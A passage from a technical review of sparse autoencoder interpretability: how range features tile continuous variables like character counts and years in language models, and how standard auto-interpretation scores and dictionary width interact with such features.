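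The last-digit features may reflect spelling as much as time. Llama 3 splits a four-digit year into two tokens after the third digit, and Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations at the last token, which for 1957 is "7". A feature that fires there could be responding mainly to that digit. "Years ending in 7" would still describe the feature accurately on these prompts, but it may not be evidence of how the model represents time.

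Bhalla and colleagues average this reconstruction result over manifolds and types of SAE, so it does not show whether the dictionaries with 65,536 features divided the variables more finely than those with 32,768. The comparison would be uneven in any case, because they set out to analyse only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations, and none of the larger TopK or BatchTopK dictionaries reached that level.

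Bhalla and colleagues compared features between types of SAE. Individual feature directions matched only weakly from one SAE to another, but the SAEs' activations as a whole matched well on inputs from a single manifold. For the character count, by contrast, the ranges themselves stayed nearly the same. The two findings are compatible, since Gurnee and colleagues varied the size of one kind of dictionary and Bhalla and colleagues also varied the kind. A particular set of ranges can therefore partly reflect the choice of SAE, even when the geometry behind them is stable.

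### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

Not every ordered quantity can be expected to have tidy range features. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested bracket depth (how many brackets are open at a given point), the indentation of Python code, row and column position in a table, and the size of numbers, rounded down to a power of ten. They used two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, but only the Gemma models had ready-made SAEs, each with about 16,000 features.

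At four layers of each Gemma model, they took the 20 features whose average activation varied most with the variable. They called a feature selective if its highest average was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its average only rose or only fell as the value increased. The table shows how many features were selective and how many were monotonic at the layer with the most selective features, along with the number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variation between values.

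| Variable | Dimensions | Selective features out of 20 (2B model, 9B model) | Monotonic features out of 20 (2B model, 9B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 15, 9 | 4, 5 |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 7, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Table row | 1–4 | 8, 10 | 2, 1 |
| Size of a number | 4–5 | 12, 10 | 0, 0 |

Bassi and Tomar report clean tiling for bracket depth. For indentation and table rows, the features mostly picked out the first value, such as no indentation or the top row, and were less specific to the other values. They found no orderly family of features for the size of numbers.

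The absence of monotonic features is weak evidence for that last conclusion. A feature for the middle of a range rises and then falls, so even a perfect tiling would have very few monotonic features. The features' average activations changed erratically as the numbers grew, and the average activation vectors showed no clear order, which is stronger evidence. But the labels were coarse, with every number from 100 to 999 in one group, and the numbers came from web text, where they could be prices, dates or something else. The model may represent size in a more orderly way within each of those uses.

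Much of the apparent line in the bracket result could also be a contrast between having no open brackets and having some, because the average activation vectors for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while the vector for depth 0 differs from them. Probes for the exact depth were at least 99% accurate on the tokens used for training but only 53–57% accurate on new ones. Bassi and Tomar suspect that the probes had learned shortcuts from particular bracket characters. Some of the selective features could also rely on such shortcuts.

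They propose that manifolds are clean when the value can be worked out from the token itself, and messier when the model has to combine information from several positions or interpret meaning. The character count doesn't fit this well, because it depends on every earlier token in the line and still has the cleanest family of all. Gurnee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the representations they studied were so crisp because the model does the task very well.

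The character-count result carries over to other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families of open models on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models put the line break in the right place 12–20% of the time, compared with 78% for Gemma-2-9B. The best R² for a linear probe of the count was 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 in GPT-2. In the two stronger models, the average activations traced a smooth, ordered curve.

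They then searched public SAEs for Llama, Gemma and GPT-2 and ranked the features by how much their average activation varied with position. In each model, the top 20 features peaked at positions spread over nearly the whole line. One Llama feature peaked near the 62nd character and one Gemma feature near the 69th. GPT-2's features were less tidy and clustered more at the edges, which fits its poor performance at the task.

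This is weaker evidence than the Haiku study for two reasons. Every line had the same maximum width, so a feature that tracked the characters remaining would look just like one that tracked the characters so far. And T-Tech tested whether the features could reproduce the curve by checking whether it lay in the subspace they span. Twenty directions can easily contain a curve that needs only three or four dimensions, even if the features fire at the wrong times. Gurnee and colleagues used the features' actual activations, which is a harder test.

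### How much one range feature explains

A single range feature can carry little information about a variable, even when its description is perfect. Suppose a variable is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and ten features each cover a separate range of 10. Each feature is on inside its range and off outside it. "On from 40 to 50" is then a complete and exact description of one of them.

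Now suppose we have to guess the variable. With no information, the best guess is 50, and the expected squared error is the variance, 100²/12, or about 833. If we can check one feature, the best guess is the average value for whichever state it is in. For a feature that is on for a share p of the time, with an average value of m when it is on, the share of the variance that it explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{(m-50)^2}{833}$$

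For the feature covering 40 to 50, p is 0.1 and m is 45, so it explains 0.3% of the variance. When it is off, which is 90% of the time, our guess moves only from 50 to 50.6. When it is on, we know the value to within 5, but our guess moves only from 50 to 45 because 50 was already close. The feature for 0 to 10 explains 27%, because when it is on it corrects a guess that was wrong by about 45.

All ten features together explain 99%. The only error left is the spread inside a single range, which is a hundredth of the original variance. With n equal ranges, the family explains 1 − 1/n². More ranges improve this slightly, while each feature explains less and less:

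| Number of ranges | A feature next to the middle | A feature at either end | Average feature | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 56% | 31% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 27% | 11% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 14% | 5.3% | 99.75% |
| 40 | 0.005% | 7.3% | 2.6% | 99.94% |

The descriptions are perfect in every row, so an ideal per-feature score would be too. Going from ten ranges to forty would leave the family's average score unchanged, while the average feature would explain about a quarter as much of the variable. A range feature can therefore score perfectly while explaining almost nothing about the variable as a whole. This isn't strictly inflation, because no score has risen.

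The contrast between the middle and the ends depends on measuring error by squared distance. If we instead count bits of information about which of the ten ranges the value is in, every feature provides 0.47 of the 3.32 bits, or 14%. The middle feature then no longer looks useless, but any single feature still provides far less than the whole family. We also can't get the family's share of the variance by adding up the ten individual shares, which sum to 110% because one feature being on already implies that the others are off.

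Real range features overlap and vary in strength, so a family of them can explain more of the variance than ten on/off features can. Last-digit features would explain less than range features. For the years 1900 to 1999, ten decade features would explain 99% of the variance and ten last-digit features would explain the remaining 1%. A single last-digit feature could be perfectly described as "years ending in 7" and still explain less than 0.1%.

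### Do range features hide the variable?

A variable can be recoverable from the full set of features even when a single feature explains little of it. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as equally valid descriptions of the count, with the features serving as approximate local coordinates along the curve. Only a handful of features are needed to read off the count.

The history of the study supports them. They first tried using only probes and interventions, without features, and it went badly. They had not realised that the model tracks line width separately from the character count, they did not expect to find the line width only on the line-break tokens, and they started with probes that assumed a single direction. The features showed them which quantities to look for. Several counting features were often active at once with different strengths, which made them suspect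 that the features were dividing up a continuous curve. *The Future of Interpretability is Geometric*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the study as proof of structures "that SAEs alone cannot reveal". That is fair about the curve, but the post leaves out that the features led the researchers to look for one.

The same researchers also give the best evidence on the other side. Before measuring how the features responded to position, they saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the passages where each one fired did not show clearly how they differed. The features' roles became clear only on the artificially wrapped text. Another family in Haiku represents how many characters were left over when a line ended early, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that someone glancing at examples could dismiss its members as "newline" features.

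Automatic descriptions have had similar trouble. T-Tech found that published descriptions of position features in open models often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position. Bhalla and colleagues argue that such failures are expected when features tile a manifold, because only the group has geometric meaning. They add that inspecting a single direction can even suggest a meaning that isn't there. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*, Goodfire's post about their work, compares the problem to that of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant.

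Local coordinates are useful only to someone who knows which features belong together and in what order. In Haiku, that means picking ten features out of 10 million. Gurnee and colleagues did this by sorting activations by character count, which works only for someone who already suspects that the count matters. Ten features also have about 1.8 million possible orders, counting an order and its reverse as one. Sorting the features is trivial if their descriptions give correct ranges. Without the ranges, a reader would have ten categories and couldn't tell that the first is closer to the second than to the ninth.

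The features' directions only partly indicate their order. In Haiku, neighbouring features point in similar directions, features further apart have negative cosine similarity, and features further apart still have positive similarity again. Ranking the features by similarity to the first one could therefore put a distant range ahead of a closer one.

It isn't always clear which features belong to the family, either. The Haiku feature for 20 to 45 characters fires mainly in passages with long lines, so it could belong with the character count or the line width. In Gemma-2-2B, Bassi and Tomar found that the feature that fires sharply at bracket depth 0 was also among the top 20 for at least one other variable. They think it and three similar features mark the beginning of a structure in general. Features at the ends explained the most variance in the invented example, but in a real model such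 a feature may not be specific to the variable.

Explanations in terms of features carry what Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax", even when the reader has the whole family of features in order. To explain how an attention head detects the end of a line, one has to list which count features interact with which width features, which could mean up to 100 pairs if there were ten of each. In terms of the curves, the same mechanism is a single rotation.

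Whether the variable is hidden therefore depends largely on whether the descriptions give the ranges. Descriptions as vague as "text with line breaks" would hide it, but they also don't predict well when each feature fires, so a good test should give them low scores. High scores would hide the variable only if the descriptions left out the quantity and still passed the test. Whether they pass depends on what other passages the test includes.

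There is also little evidence that a larger dictionary makes the problem worse. The ten Haiku features were hard to recognise even though their ranges were broad, and features in the dictionaries of other sizes had similar ranges.

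## How the standard scores treat a narrow feature

For most per-feature scores, an explainer model describes the feature and a judge model uses the description to predict where it fires. The methods differ in what the judge predicts and which passages it has to tell apart. For a range feature, the choice of passages can determine whether a vague description scores well.

### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

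Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced simulation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). As Zhang and Wang describe it, GPT-4 read five 64-token passages in which a neuron fired strongly, with each token's activation converted to a whole number from 0 to 10. Using only the description it had written, GPT-4 then predicted a number from 0 to 10 for every token in the test passages. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the predictions â, over all tokens together:

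$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar{a})(\hat{a}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\hat{a}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The test set was either five random passages or a mix of five random passages and five in which the neuron fired strongly.

Predicting every token is expensive, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used yes-or-no questions and open judge models in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Zhang and Wang put the cost at about 1,300 US dollars for 1.5 million features, compared with about 200,000 for earlier methods.

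In detection, the judge reads whole passages and decides whether each one fits the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* gives a typical current set-up with passages of 32 tokens. The explainer reads the ten passages in which the feature fires most strongly. The judge then classifies ten top-activating passages and ten negatives, which are passages in which the feature does not fire. The negatives are a random sample from the corpus. The score is the area under the ROC curve, and for yes-or-no answers this equals the balanced accuracy:

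$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of activating passages accepted} + \text{share of negatives rejected}\right)$$

A judge that accepts everything, or guesses, gets 0.5. SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, also uses detection, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. In the original version, as Zhang and Wang describe it, the feature fires somewhere in all 70 test passages, but 20 of them have the wrong tokens marked. Other pipelines mark tokens in passages where the feature doesn't fire at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) explains that Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their scores, does this.

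Paulo and colleagues report that, of these methods, fuzzing correlates best with simulation, because most activations are zero and simulation largely consists of finding the tokens with nonzero activations. They also note that a description can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection if it names the right tokens but omits the context the feature requires. For example, "the digit 7" might score this way for a feature that fires on years ending in 7.

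Purity comes from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025). The judge rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, from 0 to 2, and the method discards the ambiguous cases. The remaining passages are then ranked by the feature's real activation. The score is the average precision:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Here Pₙ is the share of the top n passages that express the concept, and Rₙ is the share of all passages expressing the concept that are in the top n. A high score means the strongest activations occur in passages about the concept.

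Paulo and colleagues also describe surprisal scoring. A language model reads each passage with and without the description, and the score depends on whether the description improves the model's predictions more on activating passages than on the others. A description such as "years from 1940 to 1949" should help the model predict the digits of a date. "Between 20 and 45 characters into the line" would hardly help it predict any particular word, so surprisal scoring could give a low score to a correct description of a count feature.

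### Narrowing can raise or lower the score

Suppose a variable has 100 equally common values, from 0 to 99, and a feature fires on w consecutive values, none near 0 or 99. Suppose also that every test passage contains exactly one value, and that the judge reads it correctly and applies the description literally. Any loss in the detection score then comes from the description.

If the description is too broad by five values on each side, the judge accepts every activating passage, but it also accepts ten of the 100 − w values where the feature is silent. The balanced accuracy is

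$$1 - \frac{5}{100-w}$$

The score is 0.90 for a feature covering 50 values, 0.944 for one covering 10, and 0.947 for one covering 5. The narrower features score slightly higher because the same ten mistakes are a smaller share of their negatives.

Now suppose that the description has the right width but is two values too high. The judge rejects two values where the feature fires and accepts two where it doesn't, which gives

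$$1 - \frac{1}{w} - \frac{1}{100-w}$$

The scores for the same three widths are 0.96, 0.889 and 0.789. Two values are 4% of a range of 50 but 40% of a range of five, so the narrowest feature's score falls the most. The result therefore depends on the kind of error and on whether errors shrink as ranges narrow.

Errors could well shrink as the range narrows if they come from the small number of passages the explainer reads. Suppose it reads ten passages drawn evenly from the feature's range and writes down the lowest and highest values it finds. On average, its description covers 84% of a range of 50, 90% of a range of 10 and 95% of a range of 5, which gives balanced accuracies of about 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98. Splitting could raise scores in this way without any change in the quality of the explainer, but the gain is modest, at about 0.06 for a tenfold reduction in width.

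Pipelines that use only the strongest activations would reduce this advantage. A range feature usually fires most strongly near the middle of its range, so the explainer would receive only central values and describe too narrow a range. If the activating test passages are also the strongest ones, the judge never classifies the values the description omits. A feature covering 50 values could then get a perfect score with a description of only the middle 20.

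*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* summarises earlier findings that support the same conclusion. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations are specific but don't capture everything the feature responds to, while examples from all levels of activation can lead to descriptions that are too broad. Overlap between the examples used to write a description and those used to test it may also raise its score. Chen found that delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, reuses a random seed, so the explainer has already read 10 of each feature's 50 test examples.

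*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports average detection scores of about 0.66 to 0.69 for SAE features of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Typical errors are therefore much larger than in these examples, although most of those features are presumably not range features.

### Random and neighbouring negatives

The negatives so far were a random sample of all the values outside the range. Neighbouring negatives come only from values just outside it. If they come from the ten values on each side and the description is five values too broad on each side, the judge accepts half of them, and the balanced accuracy is 0.75 at every width. The table compares the two kinds of negative.

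| Error in the description | Negatives | Width 50 | Width 10 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 values too broad on each side | random | 0.900 | 0.944 | 0.947 |
| 5 values too broad on each side | neighbouring | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Shifted by 2 values | random | 0.960 | 0.889 | 0.789 |
| Shifted by 2 values | neighbouring | 0.930 | 0.850 | 0.750 |
| Edges taken from ten examples | either | 0.919 | 0.951 | 0.977 |

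Neighbouring negatives remove the advantage that a narrow feature gets from an overly broad description, but not the advantage it gets from having ten examples of a smaller range. The second advantage arises when a description is too narrow, and such a description never leads the judge to accept a negative.

The kind of negative matters far more when the variable is rare. Suppose the variable occurs in 1% of passages, and a feature fires on ten of its 100 values. The description "any value of this variable" is wrong for about 90% of the passages that contain the variable, but only about 0.9% of random negatives contain it, so the judge correctly rejects the other 99.1%. The balanced accuracy is about 0.995, compared with 1 for a description that gives the exact range. With neighbouring negatives, the same "any value" description would score 0.5.

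A real test would rarely detect the difference of 0.005. With ten random negatives, each mistake lowers the score by 0.05. There is a 91% chance that none of the ten contains the variable, in which case "any year" and "1940 to 1949" get the same score. The choice of passages also adds noise. When *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* varied only which ten of the 100 strongest passages the pipeline used, stable differences between features accounted for 18% of the variance in detection scores for Pythia-160M and 7% for the larger model Apertus-8B. Even so, detection was the most stable of the four methods overall.

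Random negatives also make broad descriptions safer for a rare variable. Accepting too many values barely lowers the score, while missing two of the feature's ten values lowers it by 0.1. All ten features that tile a variable could share the description "any value of this variable" and score 0.995 each. That shared description would hide the variable's structure, and the scores would not reflect this. A feature covering a single value would score just as well with the same description, so under these conditions narrowing a feature has almost no effect on its score.

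Zhang and Wang recount a similar criticism that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made of simulation. A feature might fire only on "don't stop" or "can't stop", but the description "stop" would still score highly. Such descriptions cover all the activations, and simulation penalizes them too little for the extra cases they include.

The correlation formula penalises explanations that are too broad. On a very large sample of random text, if an explanation predicts that a feature fires on every value of a rare variable but it really fires on a tenth of them, the correlation is about 0.32, the square root of one tenth. But a mixed test set contains only five random passages, which would usually not include the variable. If the strongly activating passages also contain only values the feature fires on, the test set has no counterexamples to the explanation "any value of this variable". Using only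 random passages doesn't solve this, because five of them would almost never include an activation of such a narrow feature.

The same applies to purity. If the ranked passages were sampled at their natural frequencies, "any value of this variable" would get an average precision of about 0.11, since 90% of the passages about the variable would not activate the feature. If the sample contained only activating passages, the score would be 1. A range feature's score can therefore depend more on how the test passages were chosen than on the method.

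The negatives in these pipelines are random passages, or passages with misplaced marks. Choosing negatives with nearby values directly requires knowing which variable the feature belongs to, and a method that scores one feature at a time lacks that information. A pipeline could instead take negatives from passages that activate features with similar directions. For a tiled variable, these passages should often have nearby values.

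### Years are visible to the judge, but counts may not be

The discussion so far assumes that the judge can read the variable's value. This is reasonable for years, because a judge that sees "1943" in a passage can check it against "1940 to 1949". But a character count doesn't appear in the text. The judge would have to count characters from the last line break to the right token, and in detection it wouldn't know which token that is. None of these studies measured how well judges do this, so the likely effect on scores has to be inferred.

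Misreading the count would lower scores most for features with narrow ranges. If the description is exact but the judge's estimate is always five characters too high or too low, the balanced accuracy would be 0.90 for a range of 50 characters, 0.72 for a range of 10 and 0.47 for a range of 5. An error of that size is realistic, because five characters was also the typical error when Gurnee and colleagues used a probe to read the exact count from Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations. The judge's error could be larger, because a model that represents the count internally may still be unable to apply a numerical description to a passage. Finer splitting would probably lower scores for these features.

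Cropping can remove the line break that the judge would have to count from. The GPT-2 passages on Neuronpedia have 17 tokens, usually with the strongest activation in the middle. An English token averages roughly four characters, so these passages show only about 32 characters before the peak. If a feature fires most strongly 55 characters into a line, they don't include the line break. SAEBench's 21-token passages show about 40 characters before the peak, which is still too few. Newer Neuronpedia passages for Gemma have 127 tokens and would include the break more often.

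The explainer may have the same problem, since it usually reads short passages too. Passages for a feature that fires near the start of a line could show the preceding line break, but those for a feature that fires further along would look like unrelated fragments. This may help explain T-Tech's finding that published descriptions of position features often missed their role in tracking position.

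Detection could also give character-count features high scores for explanations that don't mention the count. A passage of 32 tokens has about 130 characters, so if the text wraps at 60 characters, it runs through about two lines. A feature for 20 to 45 characters and a feature for 35 to 60 would then both fire somewhere in nearly every such passage. The negatives would mostly be passages from the middle of long paragraphs, with no recent line break. The explanation "text with line breaks" would separate the two groups well, so it could earn a high score for every feature in the family.

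Of the standard methods, fuzzing with misplaced marks comes closest to using neighbouring negatives for a character count. Every token has a character count, so a misplaced mark usually lands on another value of the same variable. The explanation "text with line breaks" would fit the correct and incorrect marks equally well, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.5. An explanation that gave the exact range would score higher only if the judge could count characters. For a feature that responds to particular years, a misplaced mark would usually land on an ordinary word, so the explanation "any year" would still score well unless the passage mentioned several years.

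Some of these features may not go through the usual scoring. According to Zhang and Wang, the pipeline from Paulo and colleagues sets aside features that depend strongly on position, and features whose strongest activations involve at most 20 different tokens. Position probably means place in the passage rather than in the line, so the first filter might miss a character-count feature. The 20-token limit could catch many year features in Llama 3, where the last token of a four-digit year is always one of ten digits. A feature for the 1940s that fires on that last token would be set aside, even though it responds to much more than the digit itself.

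### Scoring the order of activations

Detection counts all activations equally, so a passage that barely activates a range feature counts the same as one that activates it most strongly. DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), developed by Zhang and Wang, takes activation strength into account. The explainer reads the 20 passages that activate the feature most strongly, with the top token marked but no activation values shown, and is instructed to write an explanation of at most 15 words. The judge then answers 20 questions, each of which requires ranking three passages with high, medium and low activation. The score is the share of questions in which the whole order is correct, and random guessing would average one in six.

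Zhang and Wang tested whether scoring methods detect a description that gets the order of activation strengths wrong. They created 80 artificial features, each activated strongly by one kind of passage, moderately by another and not at all by a third. For each feature, they wrote a correct description and one that swapped the strong and moderate kinds. They counted how often each method scored the correct description higher, using 18 sets of three passages per feature.

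DAME scored the correct description higher than the reversed one for all 80 features. A method that sorts activations into fixed bins, as simulation does, did so for 67, and no binary method did so for more than 22. With ties counted as half, accuracy was 58% for binary detection, 31% for a detection method modelled on SAEBench's, and 24% for a version of fuzzing. The last two methods therefore scored the reversed description higher more often than the correct one.

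The result shows that yes-or-no scoring doesn't measure activation strength, which is unsurprising because both descriptions implied the same answer to every yes-or-no question. It doesn't show that DAME finds the edges of a range more accurately. A range description can be wrong about where the feature fires, but the descriptions in each of the 80 pairs didn't differ on that.

DAME may still suit range features better than detection with random negatives does. Suppose a feature fires most strongly for 1945 and weakly for 1940 and 1950. The three passages might mention 1945, 1948 and 1950. "Any year" would give the judge no reason to put them in order, so its expected score would be about 17%, however rare years are in the corpus. The weak activations at the edges of the range would partly substitute for neighbouring negatives.

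An exact range that left out the peak would do no better, though. All three years fall within "1940 to 1950", so the judge would again have to guess their order. Under DAME, "years around 1945, most strongly 1945 itself" would score well, while an accurate statement of the limits would score poorly. If the feature fired about equally at every value in its range, the order would depend on something other than the year, and no description of the range could predict it. Character counts would remain difficult because DAME's passages are only 16 tokens long.

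### Scores that don't depend on the description

A judge might also score highly because of the test's layout. Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2. In 91.3% of the activating passages, the strongest activation was on the middle token. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

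Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in the negatives were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880. But another rule, which uses only the number of marks and so isn't affected by their positions, scored 0.969. The negatives had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 in the activating passages.

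Chen also proves a limit on what any such rule can achieve. If P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of marks in activating passages and negatives, and TV is the total variation distance between them (0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap), then

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\right)$$

Drawing the marks in negatives from the same distribution as those in activating passages would lower the limit to 0.5. Chen derives this remedy but has not tested it. SAEBench's detection test has no marks, so these rules don't apply to it.

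The judges may not have used the layout as a shortcut. In the 50 features that Chen examined most closely, they rarely followed the layout when it conflicted with the correct answer, though there were only 16 such test items for each judge. Chen also compared simulation scores from a commercial model called Jev on the stored passages and on passages cut at random positions from ordinary web text. The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the randomly cut ones, but the ranking of the 49 features stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.73). The two sets also differed in passage length and in their share of random passages, so the difference in cropping may not explain the whole drop.

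Training a judge on such data creates a clearer problem, because the judge can get most of its score without using feature descriptions. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. The same model trained without descriptions reached 83% of the score it reached with them.

Predictions based only on a token's position in the cropped passage could also score higher for narrower ranges. If every passage has 17 tokens with the activation in the middle, a judge could predict 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest. A feature for a range of 25 characters might fire equally on six tokens in a row, and this prediction would have a correlation of 0.34 with its activations. For a range so narrow that the feature fired on only the middle token, the correlation would be 1. A simulation score could therefore rise as the ranges narrowed, even if the predictions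 made no use of character counts. A year feature that fires only on the last token of a year would not benefit from narrowing in this way, because it fires on one token whether it covers a decade or a century.

Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get without the description, and checking what happens when the judge gets another feature's description. On the passages cut at random, Jev's average fell from 0.331 to 0.013 with the wrong descriptions, so it was clearly using the right ones. For range features, the source of the wrong description matters. A description about cooking would score badly for a feature that covers the 1940s, but that wouldn't show that the judge can tell the 1940s from the 1950s. Swapping descriptions between neighbouring ranges would test this. If the scores barely changed, they would be measuring whether the judge recognises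 the variable rather than the specific range.

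## Whether scores rise with dictionary width, and what other measures show

Average interpretability scores usually rise as dictionaries get wider, but the rise may have little to do with continuous variables. The largest comparison, the benchmark *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 200 SAEs of seven types, each trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M with a dictionary of about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. Every SAE received the same 500 million tokens in the same order, and at each width the researchers aimed for the same six levels of sparsity, from 20 to 640 active features per token.

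They then ran detection on 1,000 live features from each dictionary. The score, averaged over SAEs with 40 to 200 active features per token, generally rose with width for all seven types. It also rose with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000 to one million features, at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Karvonen and colleagues show the scores by width only in charts, so the direction of the trend is clearer than its size.

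The sparsity match is approximate because SAEs with a sparsity penalty can miss their targets, although TopK SAEs hit them exactly. The average over 40 to 200 active features may therefore mix different sparsities at different widths. This matters because Karvonen and colleagues find that sparser dictionaries are often easier to interpret. Their Gemma Scope charts are more useful here because they plot the score against sparsity with a separate line for each width.

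### Why the score could rise without better descriptions

SAEBench tests each feature on only 14 passages. Ten are random, two come from the feature's strongest activations, and two are sampled from its other activations, with stronger ones more likely to be chosen. The score is the share of passages the judge classifies correctly. A judge that answered that none of the 14 passages activated the feature would score 0.714 without using the description, because ten of its answers would be right.

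Random passages carry so much weight that the average score could rise simply because features become rarer. If 80 features are active on a typical token, the average feature fires on about 2% of tokens in a dictionary of 4,096 and on about 0.12% in a dictionary of 65,536. A random passage is less likely to resemble what a rare feature responds to, so the judge is less likely to accept it by mistake. Suppose a judge recognises 60% of activating passages. It scores 0.71 if it wrongly accepts 25% of the random ones and 0.74 if it wrongly accepts 20%.

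Karvonen and colleagues take the trend as a sign that individual features become more interpretable. That may be true, but a test with only random negatives can't show whether scores rise because the descriptions are better or because the negatives are easier. Rarer firing would also raise the scores of features for discrete concepts, so the trend isn't evidence that wider dictionaries tile continuous variables.

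Another of their experiments suggests caution about small gains. They trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on an untrained copy of it with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model had only slightly higher detection scores, although they did much better on tests with known concepts. A dictionary can therefore score fairly well on detection even when there is little in the model to understand.

### Concept isolation gets worse for most designs

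Scores on tests of how well a few features isolate a concept mostly moved in the opposite direction. One such test is spurious correlation removal (SCR). Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender as well as profession. They then set the 20 features most closely tied to gender to zero and tested the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is the fraction by which this narrows the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and one trained on profession alone.

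Removing the features that carry gender works well when there are only a handful of them, but if gender is spread over many features, the remaining ones still bias the classifier. For most types of SAE, the SCR score fell as the dictionary grew.

For most SAE types, the decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues removed anywhere from 5 to 500 features, which suggests that it doesn't occur only because a fixed set of 20 features is a smaller part of a larger dictionary. The exceptions were the standard ReLU SAE, which had the lowest scores overall, and the Matryoshka SAE, which had the highest. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activations by itself, which encourages it to keep broad features. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries generally improve the interpretability of single features but can isolate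 concepts less well when the design has no such hierarchy, and they suspect that feature splitting is the cause.

Gender is a binary label in this test, but a variable tiled by range features should cause the same difficulty. Removing the two features for 20 to 60 characters would leave the features for other character counts in place. An SCR-style test for a continuous variable would have to find and remove all of its range features.

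### Other comparisons of width

Some of the apparent agreement about width goes back to SAEBench. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), for instance, states that greater width improves interpretability and cites SAEBench. *CE-Bench* (2025) provides separate support with its own contrastive score. Across 15 JumpReLU SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it finds that predicted interpretability rises consistently as width goes from 4,000 to 16,000 and 65,000 features. The comparison fixes the layer and the type of SAE but only reports sparsity next to the scores, so differences in sparsity may account for part of the trend.

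*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early study, found similar average scores across dictionary sizes, even for dictionaries with fewer features than the activation vector has entries. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, so in the paper's interpretation, wider dictionaries explain more of the model with features of about the same quality. The study followed the simulation method of Bills and colleagues, and either that method or the range of widths could explain why its results differ from SAEBench's.

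The only comparison with exact figures may not isolate the effect of dictionary width. In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed an SAE variant that also models relations between features. Its SAEBench score is 0.688 with about 6,000 features and 0.712 with about 16,000. They label both results as Gemma-2-2B, but all four measurements for the smaller dictionary are identical to those they give elsewhere for Pythia-160M, so the increase may come from a change of language model. Both scores are also slightly below what a judge would get by rejecting every passage.

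*Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of medical images, favours a middle width. It compares SAEs with expansion factors (the number of features per activation dimension) of 8, 16 and 32. It describes the features of the smallest dictionary as broad and less interpretable, and those of the largest as excessively fragmented. This is the clearest report that too much width can hurt, but the accompanying chart shows reconstruction, sparsity and dead features rather than an interpretability score.

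*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests how well automatic labels still apply when a text's language, script or wording changes. For Gemma-3-27B, the results were nearly identical with 16,000 and 262,000 features. Width could still affect detection scores on ordinary text.

Sparsity can also determine whether a wider dictionary produces more features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes SAEs trained on small networks with 64 hidden neurons. The networks solved three parity tasks (deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones) with four bits each, which limits how many meaningful features there can be. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, but at 0.01 it kept growing. The paper compares this growth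 to the way a coastline's measured length increases with a finer ruler.

The bits in a parity task are discrete, so the number of features has a natural stopping point. A continuous variable can be divided ever more finely, so a penalty strong enough to stop splitting in this toy network might not stop it for a continuous variable. If sparsity is poorly matched across widths, it would be easy to confuse the effect of sparsity with the effect of width.

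### How splitting can raise an average

Suppose dictionary A has 100 features. One covers a whole continuous variable and scores 0.60, and the other 99 average 0.75, so the dictionary averages 0.749. Dictionary B has 200 features. Of these, 150 average 0.75, and the other 50 each cover part of the variable's range and average 0.95, so the dictionary averages 0.80. If we count the variable only once in B, at its score of 0.60 from A, B's average falls to 0.749, the same as A's.

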